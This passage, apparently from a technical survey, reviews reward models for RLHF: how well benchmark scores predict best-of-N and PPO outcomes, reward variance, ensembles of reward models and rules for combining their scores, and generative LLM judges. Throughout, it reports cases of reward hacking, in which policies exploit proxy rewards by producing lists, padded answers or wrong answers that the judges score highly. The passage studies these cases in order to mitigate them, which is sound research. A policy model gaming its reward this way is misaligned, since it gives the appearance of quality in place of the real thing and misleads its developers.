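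Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) is the largest of these benchmarks. *A New Benchmark for Evaluating Reward Models and LLM Judges*, by Frick, Li and colleagues, describes its two parts. One has 16,038 pairs that users voted on in Chatbot Arena, a site for comparing chatbots. The other has 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each, which allows realistic tests of best-of-N sampling. The team also ran RLHF with a set of reward models and compared the resulting policies with the benchmark scores. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that, in this comparison, the top reward models' RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the quality of the policies trained with them.

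### Scores predict best-of-N well

Ai2's 2024 announcement of *RewardBench* listed the link between benchmark scores and policy performance as a question for future work. Malik and colleagues tested this link for best-of-N sampling with 113 reward models. For each prompt, they drew 16 responses from the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 8B and selected the one each reward model scored highest. They graded the selected responses on seven evaluations, including math, coding and factual questions. The reward models' RewardBench 2 scores correlated at 0.87 with their average results across these evaluations.

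That result is strong but unsurprising, since picking the best of 16 responses is much like picking the best of four. It depends on a fairly weak generator. With stronger generators, so many of the 16 responses were correct that the choice between them hardly mattered, and results on the different evaluations stopped correlating. The 113 models also cover a very wide range of scores, which raises any correlation. The ranking is less reliable among similar models. For example, a reward model that scored 66.7 on RewardBench 2 reached 50.0 in the best-of-16 test, while one that scored 55.6 reached 51.5.

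### Scores predict PPO poorly

The same team then trained policies with PPO, using 17 of the reward models and starting each run from the same Tulu model, which averages 54.1 on nine evaluations before PPO. The table shows five of the runs. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of evaluations, so scores can only be compared within a column.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | PPO |
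|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, with reversed labels | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The benchmark identifies very bad reward models, which produce bad policies. Above that level, policy performance barely changes with the benchmark score. Nine reward models that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts scored from about 50 to 68.5, but all nine resulting policies scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6. Each policy score comes from the best checkpoint across several settings, so differences this small are probably noise.

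The Llama reward models had the highest benchmark scores and the best best-of-16 results of the 17, but they barely improved the policy, even though Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in later training. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, fell in between. Without the three very weak reward models, the correlation between RewardBench 2 score and PPO result across the other 14 is about −0.7, mostly because of the Llama models.

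Choosing a reward model by other benchmarks wouldn't have worked better, because the Llama-based model in the table also outscores the nine well-matched models on RewardBench, RM-Bench and the correctness part of PPE. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend applying a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to one's own base model instead of downloading the finished model.

These results cover one starting policy and one algorithm. The main runs used a KL penalty weight of 0.05, and the mismatched reward models did no better when the team reran them with a weight of 0.0325. A longer run or a weaker penalty might reveal differences among the nine good reward models, because over-optimization would have more opportunity to set in.

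### Why an accurate reward model can be a slow teacher

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) offers a mathematical explanation for part of this. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards, but policy training also depends on how far apart they are.

Suppose a policy gives three responses equally often, and a reward model correctly ranks them, scoring them 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 from worst to best. Policy gradient methods such as PPO raise or lower the probability of each response according to how far its reward is from the policy's average, here 0.51. The worst response is only 0.01 below average, so the policy learns slowly. Another reward model scores the same responses 0.1, 0.9 and 0.8. It ranks the top two in the wrong order, but it scores the worst response 0.5 below average, which makes the downward push on that response fifty times as strong.

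Razin and colleagues define reward variance as the variance of the rewards across the responses that the policy is likely to give to a prompt. This differs from the variance that a distributional reward model predicts, which is the spread of possible rewards for a single response. They prove that as reward variance shrinks, the time the policy needs to improve by a fixed amount grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is ten times longer. Training with a perfectly accurate reward model can therefore be arbitrarily slow, while training with a very inaccurate one can be fast if it scores a single good response far above the rest.

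Reward variance also depends on the policy. A reward model might clearly separate the typical responses of one policy but give nearly identical scores to those of another, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. In best-of-N sampling, the spacing between scores does not matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal. This fits the contrast between the best-of-16 and PPO results, although Malik and colleagues did not measure whether low variance limited the Llama reward models.

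To test the theory, Razin and colleagues used ArmoRM as the gold reward model and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy with six different proxies. Five were Bradley-Terry models. The sixth was the gold reward itself, altered to shrink the differences between scores while keeping their order. This perfectly accurate proxy raised the gold score much more slowly than the others, which ranked 59 to 66% of the policy's own responses correctly. For the first couple of epochs, one of the less accurate proxies raised the gold score more than training on the gold reward directly.

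After one epoch, the gain in gold score had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy. The negative correlation comes partly from the experiment's design, since one of the six models was designed to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. The average of accuracy and variance had the strongest correlation, at 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training goes on. With the inaccurate proxies, the gold score levelled off sooner and sometimes fell, as is familiar from reward hacking. In a separate test with public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in its own score but not in the gold score, because it was too inaccurate.

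### Attempts to fix the accuracy measure

In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a follow-up by much of the same team, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue that some ranking errors do no harm. If a reward model wrongly prefers one poor response to another but scores both below the policy's average, training will suppress both anyway. An error can even help when the policy often gives a mediocre response and rarely gives an excellent one. An accurate reward for the mediocre response can make the policy settle on it for a very long time, so scoring it too low speeds up learning.

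They turned this into a modified accuracy that doesn't count a wrong ranking as an error when every rejected response scores below the policy's average. They trained four small policies with each of 13 reward models, chosen to span a range of RewardBench 2 scores. The modified accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with that gain stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings. The gold model was again ArmoRM, which gets about a third of RewardBench 2 wrong. The trends were similar with a different gold model and with a GPT model as the judge, so the choice of ArmoRM doesn't fully explain the weak correlation.

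*R-Align* (2026) compares two generative judges, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that score similarly on reward-model benchmarks. Each judge provided the reward for training a Qwen3-8B policy under the same conditions, and the reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. The successful judge belongs to the same model family as the policy, as in the PPO results above, but two runs are too few to show that this caused the difference.

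A benchmark closer to the intended use might predict downstream performance better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models follow an individual user's preferences, compares its ranking of reward models with their ranking after PPO and reports a correlation of 0.37. The correlations for the two older personalization benchmarks it tested were 0.03 and 0.14. All the reported coefficients are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that the comparison covered only six reward models. With so few, a correlation of 0.37 could easily be chance.

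In the post *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang objects to papers that skip RLHF runs, because readers can't tell whether the reward models are useful for training. Such runs take a lot of compute. Each of the 17 PPO experiments by Malik and colleagues took 16 GPUs for two days, while testing an 8-billion-parameter reward model on RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes.

### The predicted spread goes unscored

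To test a distributional reward model on any of these benchmarks, a developer has to reduce each predicted distribution to one number, usually its mean. Two models with the same mean for every response then get the same benchmark score, even if only one predicts the spread of raters' opinions accurately. The ties domain of RewardBench 2 comes closest to testing more than the order of responses, but it uses the gaps between single scores and also ignores the spread around each one.

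## Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a set of scalar reward models that all score the same response. Developers use the spread of the scores to estimate uncertainty, without changing how the individual models work. They then combine the scores into one reward, which they hope will be harder for a policy to hack than any single model's reward.

### Why models trained on the same data disagree

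A random seed determines a reward model's starting output-layer weights and the order of the preference pairs in training. If the developer also pretrains a new backbone, another seed determines the backbone's starting weights and which text it is trained on. The seeds make little difference on responses like those in the preference data, because the Bradley-Terry loss pushes every model towards similar margins. But the data doesn't determine the scores of unfamiliar responses, so each model extrapolates from whatever features it happened to learn.

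*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) compared 25 reward models for each task and model size. The largest models, with 3 billion parameters, ranked held-out summaries of Reddit posts with an average accuracy of 71.4% and a standard deviation of only 0.8 points between models. But when two models each picked the best of 64 new summaries, they picked the same one only 26% of the time if their backbones were pretrained separately, and 43% of the time if they shared a backbone. The models' rankings of the policy's outputs diverged further during policy training, especially under a weak KL penalty.

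Disagreement among ensemble members where labels are sparse is epistemic, because more labels there would remove it. When annotators split evenly over a joke, the members disagree little, because they all learn that the odds are about 50%. This doesn't perfectly separate epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among annotators, since members also differ more when their limited labels are noisy. The bigger weakness, already seen with length bias, is that disagreement doesn't reveal mistakes that all the members share.

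### Five constructions and what they cost

The simplest ensemble consists of full copies of the reward model, each fine-tuned with its own seed. LoRA adapters reduce the number of weights to train and store. The developer freezes one shared backbone and trains a separate set of small corrections to its weight matrices for each member. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-16 correction has about 131,000 weights instead of 16.8 million.

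Several output heads on one backbone take even less compute, because all the heads use the same hidden state. Dropout needs only one model. It switches off random parts of the network, usually only during training, but leaving it on during scoring gives a slightly different reward on each pass. In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models and averaged their weights instead of their scores, which leaves a single model.

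The table assumes five members (or five dropout passes) and a backbone of 8 billion parameters stored at two bytes each.

| Construction | Fine-tuning runs | Memory for weights | Backbone passes per response | Gives a disagreement signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full copies | 5 | 80 GB | 5 | Yes |
| LoRA adapters | 5, cheaper | Just over 16 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Heads on a shared backbone | 1 | 16 GB | 1 | Yes |
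| Dropout | 1 | 16 GB | 5 | Yes |
| Averaged weights | 5 | 16 GB | 1 | No |

Ensembles whose members also differ in pretraining take far more compute, since the developer has to pretrain five backbones. Sharing a pretrained backbone saves compute, but the members can then make the same errors, so the ensemble may protect less against reward hacking. *UMM-RM* (2025), which proposes a reward model merged from several experts, cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of linear heads.

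### Three rules for combining the scores

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three rules. For k members with rewards r₁ to r_k:

- Mean: (r₁ + … + r_k) / k
- Worst case: the lowest of r₁ to r_k
- Variance-penalised: the mean minus λ times the variance, where the variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean

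Suppose five reward models score three answers to the same prompt, and λ is 0.5.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Variance | Worst case | Variance-penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 1.0, 1.2, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| Off topic | 3.0, 0.9, 1.1, 0.8, 0.7 | 1.30 | 0.74 | 0.7 | 0.93 |
| Padded with repetition | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 2.00 | 0.004 | 1.9 | 2.00 |

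One faulty member gives the off-topic answer a 3.0, which raises its mean score above the correct answer's. The other two rules rank the correct answer higher. The padded answer ranks first under all three rules because every member overrates it.

The worst-case rule has no parameter to tune, but if one member scores a good answer too low, the ensemble does too. The variance-penalised rule depends on λ. In this example, the off-topic answer scores higher than the correct one for any λ below about 0.42. The right value also depends on the scale of the rewards, because doubling every score doubles the mean but quadruples the variance. Eisenstein and colleagues instead subtracted the standard deviation, which grows in proportion to the scores.

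### Why the rewards need centring first

A Bradley-Terry model's rewards include an arbitrary constant for each prompt, which can invalidate comparisons between models even though it is harmless within a single model.

Suppose two ensemble members score answer A at 1.0 and 0.6, and answer B at 0.6 and 1.0. The answers tie under every rule. If the first member adds 2 to all its rewards for this prompt, its predicted preferences don't change, but the scores become 3.0 and 0.6 for A, and 2.6 and 1.0 for B. The variance is now 1.44 for A and 0.64 for B, so the penalised rule favours B solely because of the shift. The worst-case rule also favours B, because the second member now gives the lower score to both answers, so only its scores count. Only the mean still ties the answers, since the shift raises both means by the same amount.

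Eisenstein and colleagues fixed the constant during training by adding a term to the loss:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) + η · (r(x, chosen) + r(x, rejected))²

The extra term is smallest when the two rewards in a pair sum to zero, so it pulls the midpoint of each pair towards zero in every ensemble member. η is set to 0.01, which is small enough to leave the margins mostly unchanged. Models trained on ratings already have a fixed zero point and don't need the term.

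The term only acts on training pairs, so members' scores can still diverge on new prompts. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that expected disagreement is the sum of two parts, one from the members' offsets for the prompt and one from their errors on particular responses. Rescaling each model's scores over a whole dataset doesn't necessarily remove the first part. A developer who samples several responses per prompt can remove it by subtracting each member's average score over those responses from its scores before combining them.

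### Good results against a gold reward model

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model method of Gao and colleagues, with a gold reward model of 7 billion parameters and a policy of 1.4 billion. Most of the proxy reward models had 44 million parameters, with further tests at 7 million and 1.3 billion. A fine-tuned model generated two answers to each of 46,000 instructions, and the gold model chose the better one. In a second version of the dataset, the researchers flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five members that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds.

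In best-of-N sampling with N up to 12,500, the ensembles' final gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average single model's with clean labels, and about 75% higher with noisy ones. The worst-case and variance-penalised rules showed no over-optimisation, but the mean rule did over-optimise on noisy labels.

Over-optimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. Without a KL penalty, the two conservative rules reduced it but did not stop it. Adding a small penalty, with weight 0.01, stopped it without noticeably lowering the gold score. A single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which made its final score much worse. A plausible explanation is that the ensemble guards against over-optimisation on responses where its members disagree, while the KL penalty keeps the policy away from responses that they all misjudge.

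The spread between members almost tripled during PPO under the mean rule with clean labels, so the policy was moving towards answers on which the members disagreed. With noisy labels, the spread started much higher and grew about 2.5 times under the mean rule, but only by about 20% under the variance penalty. Four members did noticeably better than three, and a fifth added little. The gains remained when Coste and colleagues used larger proxies or more data, so an ensemble can add to the benefits of scaling.

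The experimental design favoured ensembles, though. Labels were flipped at random, so the noise lacked the systematic mistakes that real annotators make, such as preferring long answers. The gold model also defines quality in these experiments, so any bias it has is treated as correct.

### Different backbones help, but shared errors survive

Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference labels and got less encouraging results. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, changing only the seed, and fine-tuned each one five times. This let them compare ensembles of five members with different backbones to ensembles of five members with the same backbone.

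In best-of-64 sampling on the Reddit summaries, the 3-billion-parameter ensembles with different backbones beat the starting policy 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for ensembles with a shared backbone and 85.3% for single models. In best-of-32 sampling on a dialogue task, the win rates were 81.6%, 80.5% and 77.9%, respectively. A larger T5 reward model judged the outputs in both tasks.

The gaps were much wider when the researchers trained policies with small reward models. The next table gives the judge's average scores on the dialogue task for policies trained using PPO, with 220-million-parameter reward models and the mean rule. The KL penalty weakens from left to right.

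| Reward | KL weight 0.1 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 1.43 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
| Five members, same backbone | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five members, different backbones | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

All three rewards eventually led to hacking, but an ensemble of models with different backbones delayed it and reduced the drop in performance. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, policies trained on either kind of ensemble were still improving at a KL weight of 0.01, while the policy trained on a single model had begun to get worse.

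Eisenstein and colleagues found that the choice of aggregation rule mattered less than it had for Coste and colleagues. The mean was usually the best rule or close to it, and the worst-case rule generally did worse. Eisenstein and colleagues drew at most 64 responses per prompt in best-of-N sampling, so weaker selection pressure may explain part of the difference between the two studies.

These scores may also overstate the reward models' quality, because the T5 judge was trained on the same preference data. When the researchers used PaLM 2, a general language model, to compare outputs instead, they found more cases in which quality fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. With PaLM 2 as the judge, both kinds of ensemble still beat single models in best-of-N sampling, but the difference between the two kinds was not significant on dialogue.

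Some reward hacks persisted with every ensemble. On the dialogue task, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the human data were lists. After PPO, about half of the policy's answers were lists, both with the ensemble and with three of its five members used alone. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer passages from the posts. On a third task, where the reward measured whether a news summary was consistent with its article, summaries became short and left out numbers, and ensembles helped only slightly.

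The list example is the most worrying for anyone relying on disagreement between ensemble members. The human labels showed no preference for lists, yet several separately pretrained models learned to reward them. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but that their members can all extrapolate the same way far from the training data. They expect dropout to have the same weakness.

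### Sharing the backbone

In *Scalable Ensembling for Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) tested how well an ensemble limits overoptimisation when its members share almost all their parameters. They put three linear heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter backbone, trained the heads and backbone together, and used the lowest of the three rewards. A 6.7-billion-parameter model provided the gold score. Over a long PPO run with a single reward model, the gold score rose and then fell, as usual. The three-headed model avoided most of the fall and performed about as well as three full copies. It also needed one epoch of training, while each full copy was trained for three.

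That is a large saving, but the evidence comes from only one dataset of mostly closed questions, one model family and three seeds. Caution is also warranted because fitting a linear head on fixed backbone features with the Bradley-Terry loss is logistic regression, which normally has a single best solution. Heads trained for long enough on the same pairs would therefore end up nearly identical, and their disagreement would depend more on when training stopped than on missing data. Ahmed and colleagues acknowledge Gleave and Irving's earlier finding that disagreement between such heads is only weakly related to error.

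### Averaging weights instead of scores

Averaging the weights of two neural networks normally produces a network that doesn't work, because networks trained from scratch can encode the same knowledge in incompatible ways. Averaging works in WARM because all the members start from the same pretrained model and stay close enough that interpolating between their weights also gives good models. Ramé and colleagues created variety by changing the data order, learning rate, dropout rate and starting supervised fine-tuning checkpoint. They couldn't use separately pretrained backbones, the source of variety that had worked best for Eisenstein and colleagues.

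With clean labels, averaging the reward models' weights gave almost the same accuracy as averaging their scores. With 25% of the training labels flipped, the score ensemble memorised more of the wrong labels, and the weight-averaged model was more accurate on summaries from new policies.

A simplified two-layer model explains why. Suppose each run learns a given feature with probability p. Averaging the runs' scores gives the feature influence proportional to p, while averaging their weights gives it influence proportional to p². Features that 90% and 10% of runs learn get influence of 0.9 and 0.1 under score averaging, but 0.81 and 0.01 under weight averaging. Rare features are often the ones a run uses to memorise bad labels, so suppressing them helps. But if every run learns to reward length, p is 1 and length keeps its full influence while that of other features shrinks. Ramé and colleagues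 accept that WARM would probably reproduce such a bias.

In reinforcement learning experiments on summarisation, a policy trained with WARM, which averaged the weights of six reward models, beat one trained with the best single model 79.4% of the time. The judge was the same large language model that had labelled the training data. Averaging ten models delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the best score. WARM also beat an ensemble that averaged reward models' scores. The researchers could use only two models in that ensemble, but WARM still beat it when limited to two models.

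### What work since 2025 adds

Newer work mostly supports the conclusion of Eisenstein and colleagues that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for ensembles that average their members' scores. As the number of members n grows, the gold score of the ensemble's optimal policy approaches the gold score of the policy that is optimal for the average reward model the training procedure would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so four times as many members halve it. If the members' errors average out to zero, the gold score approaches what a developer would get by optimising the gold reward itself. Averaging does not remove an error that every member shares, such as overrating lists, so even a very large ensemble would still reward lists too highly.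 The proof assumes bounded rewards and perfect optimisation, and the paper does not test ensembles experimentally.

Afrin and Shihab put numbers on the problem. If each of J members has an error with variance σ², and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ, then:

variance of the mean's error = σ² · (1/J + ρ · (J − 1)/J)

Averaging five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to 20% of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 60%, and adding more models can't bring it below 50%. In best-of-N sampling, normally distributed errors in the mean score inflate the winning score by at most √(2v · log N) on average, where v is the variance of those errors. Cutting v to 60% of a single model's lowers this bound by only 23%.

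In one of their tests, an ensemble of four reward models was worth about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and they show that random noise in that judge looks exactly like an error that all the members share.

An error shared by every ensemble member provably can't be detected from their scores alone. If every member scored lists 0.5 too high, the scores and the disagreement between members would look the same as if lists really were worth 0.5 more. Finding the error requires outside evidence, such as fresh human labels or a program that checks answers.

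One comparison of rules for combining reward models used five models to choose among 32 answers to each of 120 school maths problems. The plain mean chose a correct answer for 12 problems, the worst-case rule and an uncertainty penalty for 13 each, and the single model selected beforehand as the best for 9. The one-problem difference is too small to rank the rules. The test was also weak because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time. The five-model ensemble's average gain over a single model was 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8.

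Training a policy against an ensemble is a harder test than using the ensemble to pick from 32 answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the combined judgment of several language models and tracked its true accuracy on school maths problems. The reward curve was smoother than with one evaluator. Accuracy rose at first, then fell late in training while the combined reward kept climbing. The same thing had happened with a single evaluator. The policy had apparently found wrong answers that all the evaluators scored highly.

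## Generative judges

A generative judge keeps the word-prediction layer that a scalar model replaces, so it can write out its evaluation. A scalar model computes the reward in one pass through the network, whereas a judge can solve a maths problem, count the words or list the differences between two answers before giving a verdict.

A pointwise judge scores one response at a time, for example from 1 to 9. A pairwise judge reads two responses in the same prompt and picks the better one. Strong models tend to be more accurate as pairwise judges, while weaker ones often do better as pointwise judges. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) tested both methods on the original RewardBench. GPT-4o's best accuracy was 90.5% pairwise and 88.0% pointwise, while Llama 3.1 8B's was 74.2% pairwise and 79.3% pointwise.

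### Prompting and fine-tuning

The simplest generative judge is a general language model used without further training. The developer gives it the user's prompt, one or more responses, and instructions for evaluating them. Its judgments depend on what the model already knows, so a model that can't solve a problem will usually struggle to grade solutions to it.

However, *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that models picked the wrong response on 14.9 to 35.2% of the problems they could solve themselves. When the prompt included the correct answer, accuracy rose to about 95%. The models were apparently worse at solving problems when asked to evaluate someone else's answer.

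Fine-tuning adapts the judge's weights to preference data. In the plainest version, the developer puts both responses into a prompt and trains the model to output the letter of the chosen one:

loss = −log p(correct letter | prompt, response A, response B)

This is the same kind of loss as Bradley-Terry, but the probability doesn't have to come from the difference between two separate rewards. A pairwise judge can therefore reproduce cyclic preferences, which scalar rewards can't. Its preference can also change when the two responses swap places, so developers often train on both orders. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained a 32-billion-parameter judge this way on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories. Its choices matched the readers' votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

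To train a judge that also explains its verdicts, the developer needs written evaluations as training targets. A larger model usually generates them, and the developer discards those that reach the wrong verdict.

### Writing a critique before a scalar score

Some reward models combine text with a scalar output. Zachary Ankner and colleagues introduced one such design, Critique-out-Loud, in 2024. The model writes a critique of a response, and a single-output layer then computes the reward from the hidden state at the end of the critique. Training combines the usual next-word loss on example critiques with the Bradley-Terry loss on the scores.

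The result is still one number per response, so a developer can use the judge wherever a scalar model would fit. But the judge has to write a critique first, which makes it slower, and different critiques of the same response can produce different rewards.

### Learning to reason by reinforcement learning

Because good example critiques are expensive and preference labels are plentiful, many developers since 2025 have trained judges by reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. The judge writes its reasoning and a verdict, and the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. RM-R1, a family of reasoning judges, uses this reward.

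With GRPO, the developer might sample eight evaluations of one preference pair. If six reach the right verdict, the mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct evaluation gets an advantage of +0.58 and each wrong one −1.73. Training then makes all the words in the correct evaluations more likely and all the words in the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the pair. In *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) therefore kept only pairs that their starting judge got right between two and six times out of eight.

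Raychev, Lile and Rafailov started with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that agreed with their large judge on 60.0% of story pairs. Training it to imitate a larger model's written reasoning raised agreement to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%.

J1, another judge from 2025, adds a reward for giving consistent verdicts when the responses swap places. Raychev and colleagues added a similar bonus but later worked out that it had done almost nothing, because it doubled the reward of every correct evaluation in a group and GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation cancelled the doubling. DeepSeek-GRM, a 27-billion-parameter judge from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, writes its own principles for each prompt, critiques the responses against them, and combines several sampled evaluations.

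Newer judges are also rewarded for what they write before the verdict. Sun and colleagues gave half the reward for a correct verdict and half for the judge's own solution to the user's problem. With 20,000 preference pairs, this raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge's average score across four benchmarks from 66.9 to 72.7. An RM-R1 judge built on the same model and trained on more than three times as many pairs averaged 71.3.

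*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* instead compares the judge's critique with one that a person wrote. A correct verdict earns 1 point, plus a bonus if the main arguments match. Few datasets include human critiques, so a second model, trained on those that do, predicts the bonus for the rest. That model has to be updated throughout training, because its predictions get worse as the judge's critiques change.

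### Writing a rubric first

A rubric is a list of criteria for a good response to one particular prompt. Language models tend to write long, repetitive rubrics. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CDRRM*, report that most examples in an existing dataset had at least seven criteria, and that deleting one or two at random barely changed the accuracy of a reward model trained on the data.

Their own method has a large model analyse the chosen and rejected responses, quoting the passages that support each point, and condense the analysis into a short rubric. They keep the rubric only if a judge that follows it prefers the chosen response. A smaller model then learns to write such rubrics from 3,000 examples, using the standard next-word loss. With an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as the judge, the system averaged 85.8 on three benchmarks. Fine-tuning the judge as well raised the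 average to 87.0.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RIGHTDIFF*, trained a single model that, in one go, lists the differences between two responses, marks each as material or not, turns the material ones into criteria, and judges the responses on each criterion before giving a verdict. The teacher model that produced the training examples had to write its criteria from the list of differences alone. With the full responses in view, it might have chosen criteria to justify a preference it had already formed.

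During reinforcement learning, the judge earns a reward only if its verdict is right. The reward is then the fraction of a reference list of differences and criteria that its evaluation covers, so covering three of four points earns 0.75. The scoring counts no more claims than the reference list contains, so the judge can't raise its score by listing everything it can think of.

### From judgments to rewards

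PPO and GRPO can use a pointwise score directly as the reward. The main drawback is that the scores are coarse. If the judge gives all eight responses in a GRPO group a 7, their advantages are all zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt.

Pairwise verdicts suit DPO, which requires only a label for which of two responses is better. In online DPO, the policy writes two responses to each prompt, the judge picks the better one, and the policy trains on the result. Raychev and colleagues had the judge compare the responses in both orders and dropped the pair if the two verdicts favored different responses.

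PPO and GRPO need a number for each response, so a developer using a pairwise judge has to build one from comparisons. The obvious choice is each response's share of wins against the others. For eight responses, this takes 28 comparisons, or 56 if the judge sees each pair in both orders, while a pointwise judge gives only eight scores. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* uses a double-elimination tournament, in which a response drops out after its second loss, so eight responses need at most 15 comparisons. *RRC* (2026) builds the reward from the judge's rankings using a set of anchor responses, and reports that policies improve with more anchors and more computation by the judge.

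Rubrics give another route to a number. The judge checks each criterion k separately and answers yes (z = 1) or no (z = 0), and each criterion has a weight w, which is negative for faults:

reward = (w₁z₁ + … + w_K z_K) / (sum of the positive weights)

Suppose a user describes a fever and a stiff neck. The rubric gives 5 points for advising urgent care, 3 for asking how long the fever has lasted, and −4 for recommending leftover antibiotics. A response that advises urgent care and asks how long the fever has lasted scores 8/8 = 1. One that asks the same question but recommends the antibiotics instead of urgent care scores (3 − 4)/8 = −0.125.

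*Grad2Reward* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) divides the judge's reward among the tokens of the response. It estimates how much each token contributed to the judge's "yes" from the gradient of that answer's probability, and gives a larger share to tokens that contributed more. A Llama 3.1 8B policy trained this way scored 68.9 on a set of research questions, against 65.9 with the undivided reward. Another language model did the grading.

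### Reading a distribution from a judge

A judge produces a distribution over scores without a special output layer. Just before writing its score, the judge assigns a probability to every possible next token. The developer keeps the probabilities of the tokens "1" to "9" and rescales them to sum to one.

Most developers just take the most likely score, which discards the rest of the distribution. Suppose a judge gives these probabilities for two responses:

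| Score | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| 7 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| Most likely score | 7 | 7 |
| Average score | 7.3 | 6.8 |

The two responses tie on their most likely score, which is 7 for both. The average scores are 6 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.40 = 7.3 for A and 6 × 0.35 + 7 × 0.50 + 8 × 0.15 = 6.8 for B, so A ranks higher. If the developer instead sampled one score for each response from these probabilities, A would win 51.5% of the time, B would win 14%, and the rest would be ties.

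In Wang, Zhang and Choi's tests on RewardBench, both responses got the same most likely score in 17% of pairs with GPT-4o as the judge and 35% with Llama 3.1 8B. On those tied pairs, the average score picked the right response about 70% of the time. With a finer scale from 1 to 99, 20% and 24% of pairs still tied. Across four judges and several set-ups, the average beat the most likely score in 92 of 120 comparisons. Subtracting a penalty for downside risk from the average helped a little more, raising Llama's accuracy from 79.3% to 79.9%.

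Asking for a brief explanation before the score made the score distributions much narrower. With scores rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation for GPT-4o fell from 0.103 to 0.039. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy using the average score also fell, from 79.3% to 72.7%. These are 2024 models writing short explanations, so the accuracy result may not carry over to judges trained to reason. The narrowing probably will carry over, because it follows from how the score is produced.

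Suppose a judge is reviewing some code. In half of its attempts it notices a bug and gives a 3, and in the other half it misses the bug and gives an 8. After either piece of reasoning, the judge is nearly certain of its score, so the token probabilities show almost no spread. Sampling the whole evaluation many times would reveal the split. In general:

total variance = average variance within one line of reasoning + variance between lines of reasoning

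The token probabilities after a single critique capture only the first part. Votes over repeated samples capture both, but the judge must generate every evaluation several times. Developers can also collect votes from a panel of different models and use the entropy of the votes as a measure of uncertainty, which is zero when the panel is unanimous and highest when it splits evenly. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that panels with the same split get the same entropy, even if the individual models' confidence was low in one case and very high in another.

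### Whether the distributions are calibrated

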